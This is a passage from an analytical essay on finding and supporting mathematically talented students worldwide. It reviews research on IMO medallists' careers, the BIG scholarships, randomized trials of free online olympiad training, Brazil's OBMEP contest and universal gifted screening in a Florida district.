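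Agarwal and Gaule put the gaps for low-income countries at 34 percent for publications and 56 percent for citations. These figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. The exact equivalents are the 29 and 43 percent in the table. Even these are hard to interpret. Most contestants probably never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms. The estimates therefore combine two effects, since fewer contestants from poor countries publish at all and those who do may publish less. The gap in doctorates is easier to interpret and does not depend on adding one.

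They also estimated that if contestants from all the poorer groups had published at the rate of those from high-income countries, the contestants' total output would have been about 10 percent higher, with 17 percent more citations. More than half of the gain in publications would have come from middle-income countries, because they supplied 41 percent of contestants and low-income countries only 11 percent. A scholarship limited to the poorest countries would therefore not address most of this lost output.

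The estimate assumes that universities and journals would have room for everyone. Agarwal and Gaule mention that Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 displaced some Americans. If jobs are limited, some of the extra papers would replace papers by other people.

### What lies behind the gap

The gap in careers could arise even if universities treated everyone alike. Students in poor countries may enter contests to get into a good university rather than to become mathematicians. They may also train harder for the IMO, in which case an equal score would indicate less underlying ability. Agarwal and Gaule reply that rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials. If so, a student from a poor country who gets the same score had less help and may be more able. The comparison would then understate the loss.

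The remaining explanation is a lack of opportunity. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, which teach less and offer less attractive jobs. Graduates who have to support a family may also be unable to spend years on a doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule cannot say how much each explanation contributes.

National income is also a crude measure of opportunity. In *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret traced 2,785 people who won medals between 1986 and 2005. He too found that careers depend on the home country among people of similar talent. But the share who studied abroad differed considerably even between countries in the same region with similar incomes. Language, older compatriots at foreign universities and the quality of universities at home could all contribute to these differences. A scholarship fund that considers only income per head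 would treat these countries alike.

These contestants left school between 1981 and 2000, when applicants to foreign universities had to write for paper forms and few teenagers could look up scholarships online. The gap may be smaller now, but no comparable figures exist for recent contestants, most of whom are too young to have a research record.

### Other valuable careers

A contestant who does not become a mathematician may still put their talent to good use. Someone who runs a hospital in Hanoi or builds a software company may do more good than someone who writes a dozen papers on algebra. A database of mathematics publications would also include little of the work of a contestant who went into AI.

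Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the 2,272 contestants who had won medals and recorded whether each worked in university mathematics, in another academic field or in industry. With scores held equal, medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to work in university mathematics. They were no more likely to work in other academic fields. They were 4 points more likely to have an industry job visible online, but that difference could be due to chance.

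Agarwal and Gaule also argue that olympiad contestants have an unusually large advantage over other people in mathematics and a much smaller one in other work. If that is right, moving a contestant from mathematics into management wastes a rare ability. They accept that some contestants may make distinctive contributions elsewhere.

The online search cannot settle the question, because many medallists had no online profile. Agarwal and Gaule's figures imply that about 45 percent of those from high-income countries and 53 percent of those from low-income countries had none. A doctor, civil servant or factory owner in a poor country could easily be in this group. The claim about a special advantage in mathematics is also an assumption. It is more convincing for the few who could have done outstanding research than for an average contestant, who solves two or three of the six problems.

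The objection looks partly right for upper middle-income countries. Their medallists were as likely as those from high-income countries to work in university mathematics and 8 percentage points more likely to work in another academic field. Some medallists in this group who seem lost to mathematics are therefore doing research in other subjects. The data show no such shift for low-income countries.

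### Migration and money

Many medallists from poorer countries would have to move abroad to get advanced training. In *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), Agarwal, Gaule, Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith used a survey and hand-collected life histories of IMO medallists. They found that medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive in research as those who moved to other countries, after allowing for their talent as teenagers.

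Selection probably explains part of the sixfold difference in output associated with moving to the United States. American doctoral programmes choose applicants for their promise as researchers, which they can judge from letters, grades and early papers as well as an IMO score. People who care most about research may also try hardest to get there. Still, strong departments offer good supervisors, colleagues and funding, which probably have some effect.

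The cost of studying abroad stood out in the survey as an obstacle that kept medallists, especially those from developing countries, from the careers they wanted. Agarwal, Gaule, Ganguli and Smith estimate that removing financial barriers for the most talented could raise the scientific output of future groups of medallists by 42 percent. That estimate depends on how much of the difference in productivity comes from the move itself, so it is better read as an optimistic case. The finding about cost is more secure because it rests on what medallists reported about their own choices.

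### The BIG scholarships

Agarwal and Gaule's Global Talent Fund pays these costs for some medallists. Its BIG programme (now short for Backing Ingenuity for Growth) funds undergraduate degrees, mostly at British universities. In the 2020 study, IMO gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely as graduates of the top ten doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. Only 145 people in the study had both a gold medal and a doctorate, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

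The rules vary by university. According to University of Warwick's *GTF BIG (Backing Invisible Geniuses) Scholarship Programme*, a student starting there in 2026 had to meet four conditions:

- a medal from the IMO, EGMO or the international olympiad in physics, informatics, biology or chemistry
- overseas status for fees
- financial need
- an offer of a place in engineering, mathematics, physics or computer science

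Warwick had six scholarships, each covering three years of tuition, £13,000 a year for living expenses and another £2,000 a year from the Fund for travel and education.

Other universities offer fewer places or accept different medals. St John's College, Cambridge's *New scholarships launched for Olympiad medallists to study at Cambridge* lists two scholarships for 2026, one of them reserved for students from Central and Eastern Europe. The college accepts only gold and silver medals from EGMO. The University of Edinburgh does not accept medals in biology or chemistry, but it does accept those from the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another international contest. It gives priority to students in financial need. According to St John's College, Oxford's *Notes for Applicants*, the college considers the family's finances and may cover all or only part of the cost.

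The programme is growing quickly. The first class, which started in 2024, had 31 students from 16 countries (Global Talent Fund, *Introducing the Inaugural Class of BIG Scholars*, 2025). One of them, Dulguun Gansukh from Mongolia, went to Bristol to study engineering. The 2025 class had 47 students from 28 countries (Global Talent Fund, 2025). The two classes together came from 32 countries, according to XTX Markets (2026), the trading firm that finances the programme, so 16 countries were new in the second year. In April 2026 the firm committed $40 million to the Global Talent Fund, partly to pay for 50 new scholars a year for three years, beginning with the 2026 class.

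Women made up 12 of the 31 students in the first class, or 39 percent, a far higher share than at the IMO. Accepting medals from EGMO and olympiads in other sciences probably raises that share.

More than 80 percent of the scholars study at Oxford or Cambridge. At Trinity College, Cambridge, one in three of the mathematics students who started in 2025 had a BIG scholarship. XTX Markets also says that about a quarter of the world's recent IMO gold medallists have applied to the programme or joined it. The programme attracts very strong students, but these numbers do not show how many would have reached a leading university without it. Trinity was popular with olympiad medallists long before 2024, and some scholars might have found other funding. The Fund could learn more by following medallists who won a university place but just missed a scholarship.

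### Who cannot use a scholarship for medallists

At both St John's colleges, the university place comes before the scholarship, so a student who cannot afford Oxford or Cambridge has to complete the whole application without knowing whether they will get funding. Edinburgh lets students apply for funding before they have an offer, which removes some of that uncertainty.

Scholarship deadlines also favour students who win medals early. The IMO takes place in July, but the deadline for scholarships starting in autumn 2026 was the end of March at Edinburgh and the end of April at Warwick. A student who won a first IMO medal in the last summer of school missed these deadlines and would have had to wait a year.

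The medal requirement excludes good students. About half of IMO contestants win no medal. South Korea came sixth in 2026, yet The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Achieves Overall Sixth Place at International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that one of its six students received only an honourable mention. In the largest countries, the quota keeps many potential medallists from competing. They can qualify through another subject only if they have also trained for it.

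A bigger limitation is that the scholarships, like free tuition at a summer camp, come after most of the selection is over. Children in countries without a team, or with a team but no training, cannot win the medals that would make them eligible. This affects Africa and the Middle East most, where results fall furthest below prediction. Agarwal and Gaule also wrote in 2020 that many exceptional young people in poor countries are never discovered, and they expected that finding them would be difficult and possibly expensive.

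The Fund therefore also spends money on earlier stages. It works with educators and organizations in more than 50 countries, according to XTX Markets, and it has tested free training in a randomized trial. It gives grants to national olympiad programmes as well. Global Talent Fund's *New Sponsorship*, a call for proposals with a deadline in October 2026, invites applications from countries with an established record at the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics. This can help a country like Tunisia keep improving, but a country that has never sent a team needs another source of support.

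## A randomized trial of free olympiad training in 44 countries

If cost and distance keep able students from olympiad training, free online training should help them. From 2023 to early 2025, Agarwal and Gaule tested this with 620 students in a trial of AoPS's combinatorics course. Students given a free place got weekly live classes, graded homework and individual feedback, while the control group worked alone from the course's e-book. The Global Talent Fund ran the trial. AoPS supplied the course at a discount but had no role in the design or analysis.

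### Who reached the trial

The trial recruited students who were already near the end of the selection process. National olympiad organizations invited their best students, who had typically ranked in the top 20 of a national contest. Interested students had to open an AoPS account and complete a survey. In the last three of the four cohorts, they also attended two three-hour online workshops and took a nine-problem test. Agarwal and Gaule dropped students who did very little in the workshops or solved fewer than three or four problems.

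About 87 percent of the students in Pakistan's extended training group expressed interest in joining, but only about 15 percent of those invited through OBMEP in Brazil did. The sample therefore reflects both the olympiads' selection and the students' own decisions.

Participants in the survey were 16.5 years old on average and had 4.7 years of contest experience. More than half had travelled abroad for something other than a contest. Calculating representation ratios requires the same figures for all teenagers in the 44 countries, which are only partly available.

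| Characteristic | Share of the 620 | Population figure needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 23% | Girls' share of teenagers, about 49% | 0.47 |
| Internet at home | 96% | Share of teenagers with internet at home, about 40% worldwide | 2.4 |
| Lives in the capital | 45% | Capitals' share of the population, weighted by participants | Unknown, but very probably above 1 |
| Parent with a degree | 76% | Share of teenagers with a graduate parent | Unknown |

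The ratio for girls is the most reliable, because girls are just under half of teenagers almost everywhere. Their share in the trial is about twice their share at the IMO. This is consistent with girls' share falling further between a country's top 20 and its top six, but the trial also covers fewer countries than the IMO, and girls may have been more willing than boys to join.

ITU (2022), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported that 40 percent of school-age children had internet access at home. UNICEF USA described an earlier report in which the figure for people aged 15 to 24 was 37 percent, which would make the ratio 2.6. Both figures cover the whole world rather than the 44 countries, and access has grown since. The trial was also entirely online, so it would have put off students whom the olympiads had already found but who had no internet connection.

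The ratio for capitals depends on which countries the participants came from. In 2015, the capital had 17.5 percent of the population in Bulgaria, 3.9 percent in Ethiopia and 2.0 percent in Brazil, according to the United Nations table *Population and rates of growth in urban areas and capital cities*. About half of Mongolians live in Ulaanbaatar. A group of Mongolian students could therefore have 45 percent from the capital without any bias towards it, but the same share among Ethiopian students would give a ratio of nearly 12. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in the capital city* (2025) has comparable figures for most countries, but calculating the ratio also requires the number of participants from each country, which Agarwal and Gaule do not report. Few countries are as centralized as Mongolia, so the true ratio is very probably above 1.

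Parents' education is harder still. Eighth-graders report it in TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science achievement, but the survey's *Home Educational Resources* scale combines their answers with the number of books and study aids at home. On that scale, 26 percent of students have "many resources". If the share with a graduate parent were similar, the ratio would be about 3, but the two measures differ.

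All these students had already heard of contests, entered them and done well, so the trial cannot show what free training would do for students who had not. A Colombian trial registered as *Discovering and Supporting Hidden Talents through Math Olympiads in Colombia* concerns talented students who do not take part because they have never heard of the olympiad or cannot pay the fees and travel costs.

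### The effect of a free place

The offer of a place produced a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.31. This compares a course with a book on the same material, so the gain compared with no help could be larger. Only eight of the 620 students bought any AoPS course during the trial, and none bought one in combinatorics, so the two groups stayed separate.

The exam had six new problems and lasted two hours. Students took it at home without supervision, but widespread cheating seems unlikely, because average marks ranged from about 5 to 13 out of 42 and nobody got full marks. Agarwal and Gaule also tried the problems on standard AI tools and dropped any that the tools could easily solve, a check that would leave few usable problems today.

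About half of the students with a place barely started, and only about 15 percent stayed active to the end, so the estimated gain of 0.66 standard deviations for the whole course applies to only a small share of those offered a place. Engagement was this low even though the students had already got through the workshops and the top third on the exam could win $500 each.

The traits Agarwal and Gaule recorded did not predict well who would continue, together explaining only about 9 percent of the variation in engagement. Students stayed about 0.2 months longer for each standard deviation they scored higher on the selection test. Parents' education, English, contest experience and living in the capital made no measurable difference.

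Girls were active for 0.43 fewer months than boys with similar scores and backgrounds, a large difference given the average of 1.06 months. But the estimate is based on about 73 girls, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.81. The analysis also covers ten traits, so a chance result would not be surprising. Agarwal and Gaule don't report how the offer affected girls' and boys' exam scores separately.

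The paper describes the early exits as a failure of persistence, but its data are mainly records of completed problem sets. A student who stopped may have found the course too hard, already known the material, or had school exams to prepare for. A student who attended classes without submitting homework would also look inactive. These students would need different kinds of help, and some would need none.

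### Students who skipped the final exam

About 42 percent of the students did not take the final exam. Agarwal and Gaule gave them a score of zero, reasoning that they had not demonstrated any mastery. This keeps everyone in the comparison, but it also means that a group's average rises when more of its students take the exam, even if they have learned nothing more. Suppose the course teaches nothing and everyone who takes the exam scores 12 points. If 60 of 100 students with a place in the course take the exam, compared with 55 of 100 without one, the averages are 7.2 and 6.6 points.

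Students with a place were 5 percentage points more likely to take the exam. The difference could be due to chance, but it still affects the estimate, so Agarwal and Gaule repeated the analysis with different assumed scores for the absent students. The intervals below come from their standard errors.

| Score given to absent students | Effect of the offer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.165 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
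| 25th percentile of the control group | 0.137 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Median of the control group | 0.113 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| 75th percentile of the control group | 0.087 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Predicted from each student's background | 0.143 | 0.04 to 0.25 |

The effect is positive in every row, but it nearly halves from the first row to the fourth. Absent students had done worse on the selection test and had used the course or the book less, so they would very probably not have scored at the 75th percentile. A reasonable estimate of the effect is between 0.11 and 0.17.

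The first four rows give every absent student the same score, whichever group they were in. If the absent students in the course group were weaker than those in the control group, all four estimates are too high. If the course taught something to some of the absent students in its group, the estimates are too low. Agarwal and Gaule could have allowed for such differences by calculating the highest and lowest effects compatible with the data, but they decided against it because, with so many scores missing, the range would be wide and could easily include negative effects. The evidence that the offer helped is fairly good, but less secure than it would be if the exam results were nearly complete.

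### The 39 students who reached the IMO

Thirty-nine participants competed in the next IMO, about 22 from the control group and 17 from the course group. The course therefore did not measurably raise participants' chances of making a team. Among the 39, the course group scored 2.8 points more on the combinatorics problems than the control group's average of 6.0. On the other topics, the course group scored 0.4 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

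The gain is encouraging because it came in the one subject the course covered, on an exam that Agarwal and Gaule did not write. But the 95 percent interval for the 2.8 points runs from about 0.3 to 5.3. The size of the gain is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial. The 2.8 points are the average effect of being offered a place, and most students with a place did little of the course. Unless the future IMO contestants were much more diligent than the others, those who did follow the course would have gained far more than 2.8 points. Statistically significant estimates from small samples are often too large, and this one probably is too.

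### Capitals, strong countries and strong students

The estimates suggest that the course helped less where training was scarce. Agarwal and Gaule had expected the opposite, which would have narrowed the gap between well-placed students and the rest. The table shows the effect of the offer in standard deviations, with intervals for the differences calculated from the published standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true effects were equal.

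| Groups compared | First group | Second group | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the capital, elsewhere | 0.269 | 0.048 | 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Stronger IMO countries, weaker ones | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Above the median on the selection test, below it | 0.254 | 0.006 | 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.54 | 0.10 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The gap between students above and below the median comes closest. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the course worked in capitals and failed elsewhere, even though the 0.269 is significant and the 0.048 is not. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge the uncertainty when they present these results, but in their introduction they list larger gains for stronger students, and in capitals and countries with strong traditions, as a main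 finding, which is more than the data support.

The intervals still limit how large the hoped-for advantage could be. If students outside the capitals gained more than those in them, the difference was probably at most about 0.1 standard deviations. For students below the median, the advantage was probably at most about 0.05. For weaker IMO countries it could have been as large as 0.2, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

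If the difference between capitals and other places is real, its cause is unclear. Students in capitals did not do more of the course. They may have been able to discuss what they were learning with a coach or in a mathematics club. Agarwal and Gaule suggest something similar, that online teaching complements local support instead of replacing it.

The final exam may explain the difference by test score. It was so hard that a weaker student could have learned enough to score higher on an easier exam without being able to solve any more problems on this one. Weaker students also skipped the exam more often, and everyone who skipped it got zero whether or not they had learned anything.

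Even a course that helped everyone equally would leave the gap between them unchanged. To narrow it, an organizer would have to reserve places for students with little access to training, and the trial gives no firm evidence that a course alone would help those students much.

### Younger students in Tamil Nadu

Adajar, Duflo and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Nurturing Math Talent*, tested another AoPS course much earlier in the selection process. The students were seventh-graders at government schools in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, and their fathers were typically daily-wage workers with ten years of schooling. Agarwal and Gaule note that these students, though among the best in their schools, typically started with the mathematical knowledge of an average American seventh-grader.

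The state's education department provided the sixth-grade exam scores of 112,630 students, so students could be considered without having heard of or entered a contest. Adajar and colleagues gave 9,709 of them a booklet with the first chapter of the course textbook. Teachers had recommended a quarter of this group, and the researchers chose the rest based on their exam scores. They then used exam scores, work on the booklet, an online quiz and a measure of perseverance to select 2,490 students for the trial. About 70 percent of students cheated on the quiz.

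Two thirds of the schools were randomly assigned to the programme. Their students received a tablet with mobile internet and access to a self-paced course in prealgebra, the arithmetic and basic algebra that American students learn before taking a full algebra course. Some also got tutoring or time in a school computer lab.

The records cover every student, so representation ratios are easy to calculate. The table's share of completers is estimated from each group's share of the trial and its completion rate. Scheduled castes and tribes are groups that India's constitution lists as historically disadvantaged.

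| Group | All students | In the trial | Ratio | Among completers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 52% | 67% | 1.3 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Scheduled castes and tribes | 38% | 24% | 0.6 | 17% | 0.45 |
| Father is a daily-wage worker | 78% | 65% | 0.8 | 58% | 0.7 |
| Father finished 12th grade | 17% | 30% | 1.8 | 42% | 2.5 |

Girls are overrepresented among the Tamil Nadu students and underrepresented among the olympiad students by a factor of two. The Tamil Nadu students are four years younger and were selected using school exams and diligence. Boys did better than girls on a harder problem-solving test at the end of the trial. Searching everyone's school records therefore produces a pool with many girls, but they may not outperform boys on contest problems later.

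Children of better-educated fathers gained an advantage at both steps, even though access was free and everyone with a place had the same tablet and course. This advantage was much smaller than it might have been in a programme that families had to find for themselves.

Adajar and colleagues counted a student as having completed the course if they opened at least 80 percent of its parts, passed at least 90 percent of its quizzes and solved at least 60 percent of the challenge problems they looked at. Of the students with a place, 326 (20 percent) did so. The corresponding figure for the olympiad students was 15 percent, but it was measured differently and their course was much harder, so the difference doesn't show that the younger students were more persistent. Still, many poor children with modest preparation can evidently complete an AoPS course.

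The effect on wider problem-solving was small. Students with a place solved 0.13 more problems out of 20 than the control group, or about 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the 13 percent of students who cheated, the difference was 0.20 problems and statistically significant. But the course might have influenced who cheated, so excluding cheaters weakens the randomized comparison. The test was also much too hard, with an average score of 11 percent.

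The main results may take years to appear. In *Identifying and Nurturing Math Talent at Scale*, Adajar (2024) registered a plan to follow the students until 2030, through their grade 10 exams, admission to elite high schools and university.

### Predicting and supporting persistence

Agarwal and Gaule argue that, as AI makes advanced teaching cheaper, the number of students who benefit may depend increasingly on persistence rather than access. They add that a cheap course that could reach able students worldwide would be a large gain even if only 15 percent finished it. Their trial tested scheduled classes and weekly homework, not an AI tutor, and students might stay longer with a tutor that adapts to them and is available at any hour. But most students did not complete the Tamil Nadu course, even though it adapted its quizzes so that they got about three quarters of the questions right.

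The Indian trial suggests that persistence is easier to predict than it seemed among the olympiad students. Adajar and colleagues randomly assigned different selection methods to different schools. Of the students selected by exam scores alone, 12 percent completed the course, compared with 28 percent of those selected by their work on the sample booklet. Agarwal and Gaule had mostly tried to predict engagement from fixed traits such as age and parents' education. They also observed students' work in the workshops, but used it only to remove the least active. A programme could give a sample chapter to many students and a full course to those who work through it, which is close to what Agarwal and Gaule recommend.

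How to help students continue is less clear. In Tamil Nadu, 29 percent of students without a tutor completed the course, compared with 17 percent of those with individual tutoring and 11 percent of those with group tutoring. Adajar and colleagues cannot explain these differences, which are too large to be chance. They wonder whether tutored students became passive or tutors made slow progress seem acceptable. Working together in school computer labs almost doubled progress at first, but the advantage faded over the summer holiday.

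Supervised time at school has worked better elsewhere in India. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) studied schools that set aside time each week for Khan Academy, a free learning website, and monitored students' progress. Weekly use rose from 7 to 47 minutes, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The material was ordinary school mathematics, so the result may not carry over to olympiad training. To try this, a school would need a staff member, much like a math mentor, to book the room and keep the hour free.

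## Contests and tests that reach every school

Many American students whose schools have no math mentor never take the AMC. In Brazil, nearly every public school enters OBMEP, and for a few years a Florida school district tested all its second-graders for its gifted programme, not only those their parents or teachers had nominated. Children in both places could take part without an adult to encourage or nominate them.

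### How OBMEP works

IMPA, a mathematics research institute in Rio de Janeiro, has run the OBMEP contest since 2005, mostly with federal money. Students compete at three levels: grades 6 and 7, grades 8 and 9, and high school. In June 2026, 18.3 million students were due to take the first paper, according to Brasil Escola's *Resultado 1ª fase Obmep 2026* (2026). Sabóia's *Olimpíada de matemática reúne 5,4 milhões de crianças pelo país* (2026) reports that a version for younger children drew another 5.4 million. OBMEP reaches 99 percent of Brazil's municipalities, according to *O ensino e a aprendizagem de matemática no Brasil* (2024), a report by the education research group Iede with IMPA as technical partner.

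Under IMPA's *Regulamento da 21ª Olimpíada Brasileira de Matemática das Escolas Públicas* (2026), schools sign up online and give only the number of students at each level, not their names. Public schools enter free, while private schools pay at least R$200 per level. Students take the first paper at their own school and have two and a half hours to answer 20 multiple-choice questions. Their teachers mark the papers with IMPA's answer key.

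Each school then sends its best scorers, about 5 percent of those it enrolled, to the second paper. A school with 55 students in grades 6 and 7 sends four, and one with 385 in high school sends 20. The second paper has six questions that require written solutions. Students take it on a Saturday at an outside test centre, and IMPA marks it. More than 900,000 students qualified for it in October 2026 (Brasil Escola's *Obmep 2026* (2026)).

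The AMC uses national cutoffs for the next round, so many American schools have no qualifiers. OBMEP gives every participating school at least one place at each level it enters. The drawback is that the tenth-best student at a very strong school may not advance while a weaker student from another school does.

An adult still has to register the school and send in the answer cards, and if they miss the deadline, none of the school's students can take the second paper. But this rarely keeps a whole school out. *Recognizing Performance* (Moreira, 2017) reports that about 89 percent of Brazil's 65,000 eligible public schools took part each year, whereas most American high schools do not offer the AMC 12. Some Brazilian schools give the first paper to all their students and others only to certain classes, so a student at a participating school can still miss it.

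### Medals, training and stipends

OBMEP was open only to public schools from 2009 to 2012, the years Moreira's study covers. Private schools can now enter, but IMPA gives their students separate awards, so they do not compete with public school students for medals.

| National award, 2026 | Public schools | Private schools |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 500 | 150 |
| Silver | 1,500 | 450 |
| Bronze | 4,500 | 1,350 |
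| Honourable mention | 45,000 | 6,000 |

IMPA also limits selective schools to 1,230 of the 6,500 public medals. Selective schools include all federal schools and those that admit students by exam or lottery. The limit is much looser in high school (650 of 1,700 medals) than in grades 6 and 7 (290 of 2,650).

The 6,500 public school medallists can join a training programme the following year and may receive a monthly stipend from Brazil's national research council. The stipend was R$100 for winners of the 2022 contest, according to Tudo em Dia. Private school medallists can attend only as listeners, without a stipend. Under OBMEP's *Regulamento PIC 2026* (2026), the same applies to students who won their medal at a public school and then moved to a private one, so a poor medallist who wins a scholarship to a private school loses the stipend.

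Each state also has its own medals. IMPA's *Premiação Estadual para Alunos de Escolas Públicas e Escolas Seletivas e Privadas* (2026) guarantees every state at least one gold, three silvers and nine bronzes per level for ordinary public schools, and the same minimum for selective and private schools combined. States that win more national medals also get more state medals. State medals do not entitle students to the training, so they recognize students in weaker states but do not help them prepare for the next contest.

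### Who does well

IMPA requires schools to record the gender and race of every student they send to the second paper, so it could calculate representation ratios for all 900,000 students. Its published lists of winners include only names, schools, municipalities and states.

The best figures on gender come from Moreira's sample of about 170,000 students who scored just above or below the cutoff for an honourable mention. Girls made up 46 percent of these students and 52 percent of their classmates, a ratio of 0.88, so the gap was far smaller than among high scorers on the AMC 12. But Moreira's students were mostly younger than those who take the AMC 12. Girls may also be scarcer among medallists, because a medal is a much higher standard than an honourable mention.

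Students near the cutoff were also slightly more likely than their classmates to be white, and they came from better schools than average. About 10 percent of their classrooms were in the bottom quarter of public schools.

Iede found large differences between schools that win medals and schools that win nothing or don't take part. In grades 6 to 9, 70 percent of teachers at medal-winning schools had the appropriate training for their subject, compared with 40 percent at the others. About 15 percent of students at medal-winning schools were at least two years behind the normal grade for their age, compared with 33 percent at the others. Schools with better teachers probably also have better-off students, so these gaps do not show that trained teachers produce medallists.

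Iede looked for public schools with strong OBMEP results, national test scores and pass rates, and found 71 that teach grades 6 to 9. Of these, 63 percent were in Ceará and Piauí, two poor northeastern states with about 6 percent of Brazil's people, so a poor state can evidently have excellent schools. None of the 71 were in the North, which covers most of the Amazon. On a similar list of 80 high schools, 40 percent were in Ceará, but 69 of the 80 chose their students by exam.

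Data on winners' own families are missing. The closest evidence comes from 105 schools in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, where Iede compared OBMEP results with those of two other tests. Students' socioeconomic level was the only factor that predicted mathematics results on all three. Nationally, only 4.4 percent of 15-year-olds from the poorest third of families had an adequate level of mathematics in the international PISA survey of 2018, and one in a thousand reached level 4 of 6.

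### The effect of an award on winners and classmates

An honourable mention in OBMEP brings a certificate, a place on a public list and often an announcement in class, but no money or training, so Moreira used it to measure the effect of recognition alone. Like Ellison and Swanson in their study of the AIME cutoff, she compared students just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. OBMEP suits this method unusually well because students who missed the award were not told their score or rank, so they could not know how close they had come.

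About 13 percent of the students who narrowly missed the award took the second paper again the next year. Winning raised that share by 3.5 percentage points and the share who scored in the top tenth by 68 percent. Two years after the award, its effect on olympiad performance was still about three quarters as large. Estimates of its effect on university entrance results were too imprecise to interpret.

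The estimates for the five million classmates are more precise. Among classmates of students who narrowly missed an award, 2.5 percent took the second paper the next year, and having a winner in the class raised this share by 0.13 percentage points. Among classmates in grade 11, the share who later entered a selective university course rose by 0.31 percentage points, or about a tenth. With 30 classmates per winner, that is one extra student in a selective course for about every 11 awards.

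For that last estimate, Moreira could see university enrolment only for students who had taken the national entrance exam, and the award made classmates more likely to take it. Some of the increase could therefore come from students who would have enrolled anyway but would not have appeared in her data. She replies, reasonably, that people who get into selective courses would almost always have taken the exam, but the true effect may still be somewhat smaller.

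The gains went to classmates whose earlier test scores were in the top quarter. Students in other classes of the same grade did not improve, so news of the award at the school was not enough to produce gains. Moreira also found some evidence of harm to classmates below the median, but it depended on how wide a sample he used around the cutoff. An award seems to encourage students who are already close to succeeding. Few of the classrooms near the cutoff are in the weakest schools.

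*Role model effect in a harsh environment*, which followed 1,882 public schools in Ceará from 2009 to 2017, also reports benefits for winners' peers. It compares schools with their own past results, so an unusually able year group could produce both an award and better scores even if winners had no effect on their peers. Moreira's design is less vulnerable to this problem.

### The effect of OBMEP on schools

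Iede also tried to measure the contest's effect on whole schools, using a difference-in-differences method with the 2019 contest and adjusting for differences between students, teachers and schools. The outcomes were mathematics scores on a national test in grades 6 to 9 and on the university entrance exam in high school. The table gives the number of schools at each level of involvement, followed by the number in the comparison group.

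| Involvement | Grades 6–9: schools | Grades 6–9: effect | High school: schools | High school: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper only | 564 / 293 | None | 1,411 / 467 | Slightly lower scores, smaller gaps between students |
| Both papers | 16,104 / 1,009 | None | 13,882 / 1,995 | More students with a chance of university, wider gaps |
| At least one award | 1,218 / 5,029 | Higher scores, wider gaps | 1,585 / 5,673 | Higher scores, wider gaps |
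| Over 65% of qualifiers take the second paper | 2,732 / 1,143 | More students at an adequate level | 1,126 / 6,081 | Higher scores, smaller gaps |

Iede concludes that benefits grow with involvement. The third row is poor evidence for this because a school cannot simply choose to win awards. A school with an exceptional year group will win awards and score well on national tests even if the contest has no effect. Schools have more control over attendance at the second paper, but a school that gets its students to a test centre on a Saturday is probably well run in other ways.

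The second row comes closest to measuring the effect of normal participation, and it shows no gain in grades 6 to 9. But Iede's list of main findings includes gains for those grades when schools take part in both papers. The comparison schools in the second row are also unusual, because so few schools stay out of OBMEP. On this evidence, OBMEP is a good way to find students, but it has not been shown to improve mathematics across a school.

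### Testing every child in a Florida district

Card and Giuliano (2016) studied what happened when a large Florida school district introduced universal screening, a test for every child, in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*. To enter the gifted programme, a child normally needed an IQ of at least 130, but the threshold was 116 for children who received subsidized lunches or were still learning English. Even with this lower threshold, Black and Hispanic children made up 60 percent of all third-graders but only 28 percent of gifted third-graders.

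Before 2005, parents and teachers decided which children to refer for an IQ test. In spring 2005, the district began to give all second-graders a nonverbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in class. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 in the group with the lower threshold, could then take the full IQ test with a district psychologist. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ thresholds stayed the same.

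The share of third-graders in the gifted programme rose from 3.3 to 5.5 percent. It tripled among children with the lower threshold, from 1.4 to 4.3 percent, and rose from 5.1 to 6.6 percent among other children. The table shows each group's share of gifted third-graders in the two years before and the two years after screening reached them, with representation ratios calculated from the group's share of all third-graders.

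| Group | Share of gifted, 2004–05 | Ratio | Share of gifted, 2006–07 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61% | 1.7 | 43% | 1.3 |
| Black | 12% | 0.35 | 17% | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 16% | 0.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Subsidized lunches | 20% | 0.4 | 35% | 0.8 |
| Girls | 45% | 0.9 | 47% | 1.0 |

Some of this change was already under way. After adjusting for that trend, Card and Giuliano estimate that screening raised the odds of entering the programme by 174 percent in the group with the lower threshold, 118 percent for Hispanic children and 74 percent for Black children. The 12 percent increase for white children could be due to chance. Similar schools in other Florida districts barely changed over the same years, which makes screening the likely cause.

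In the lower-threshold group, the children found by screening had the same average IQ, about 124, as those adults would have referred anyway, but their school test scores were lower and their parents were much less likely to speak English. Parents and teachers apparently judged ability by schoolwork and English fluency.

The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011, the share of third-graders identified as gifted had fallen back to its level before screening. Adults had evidently not learned to spot the children they used to miss, so the district would have had to keep testing every year to find them.

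### Unequal preparation after universal entry

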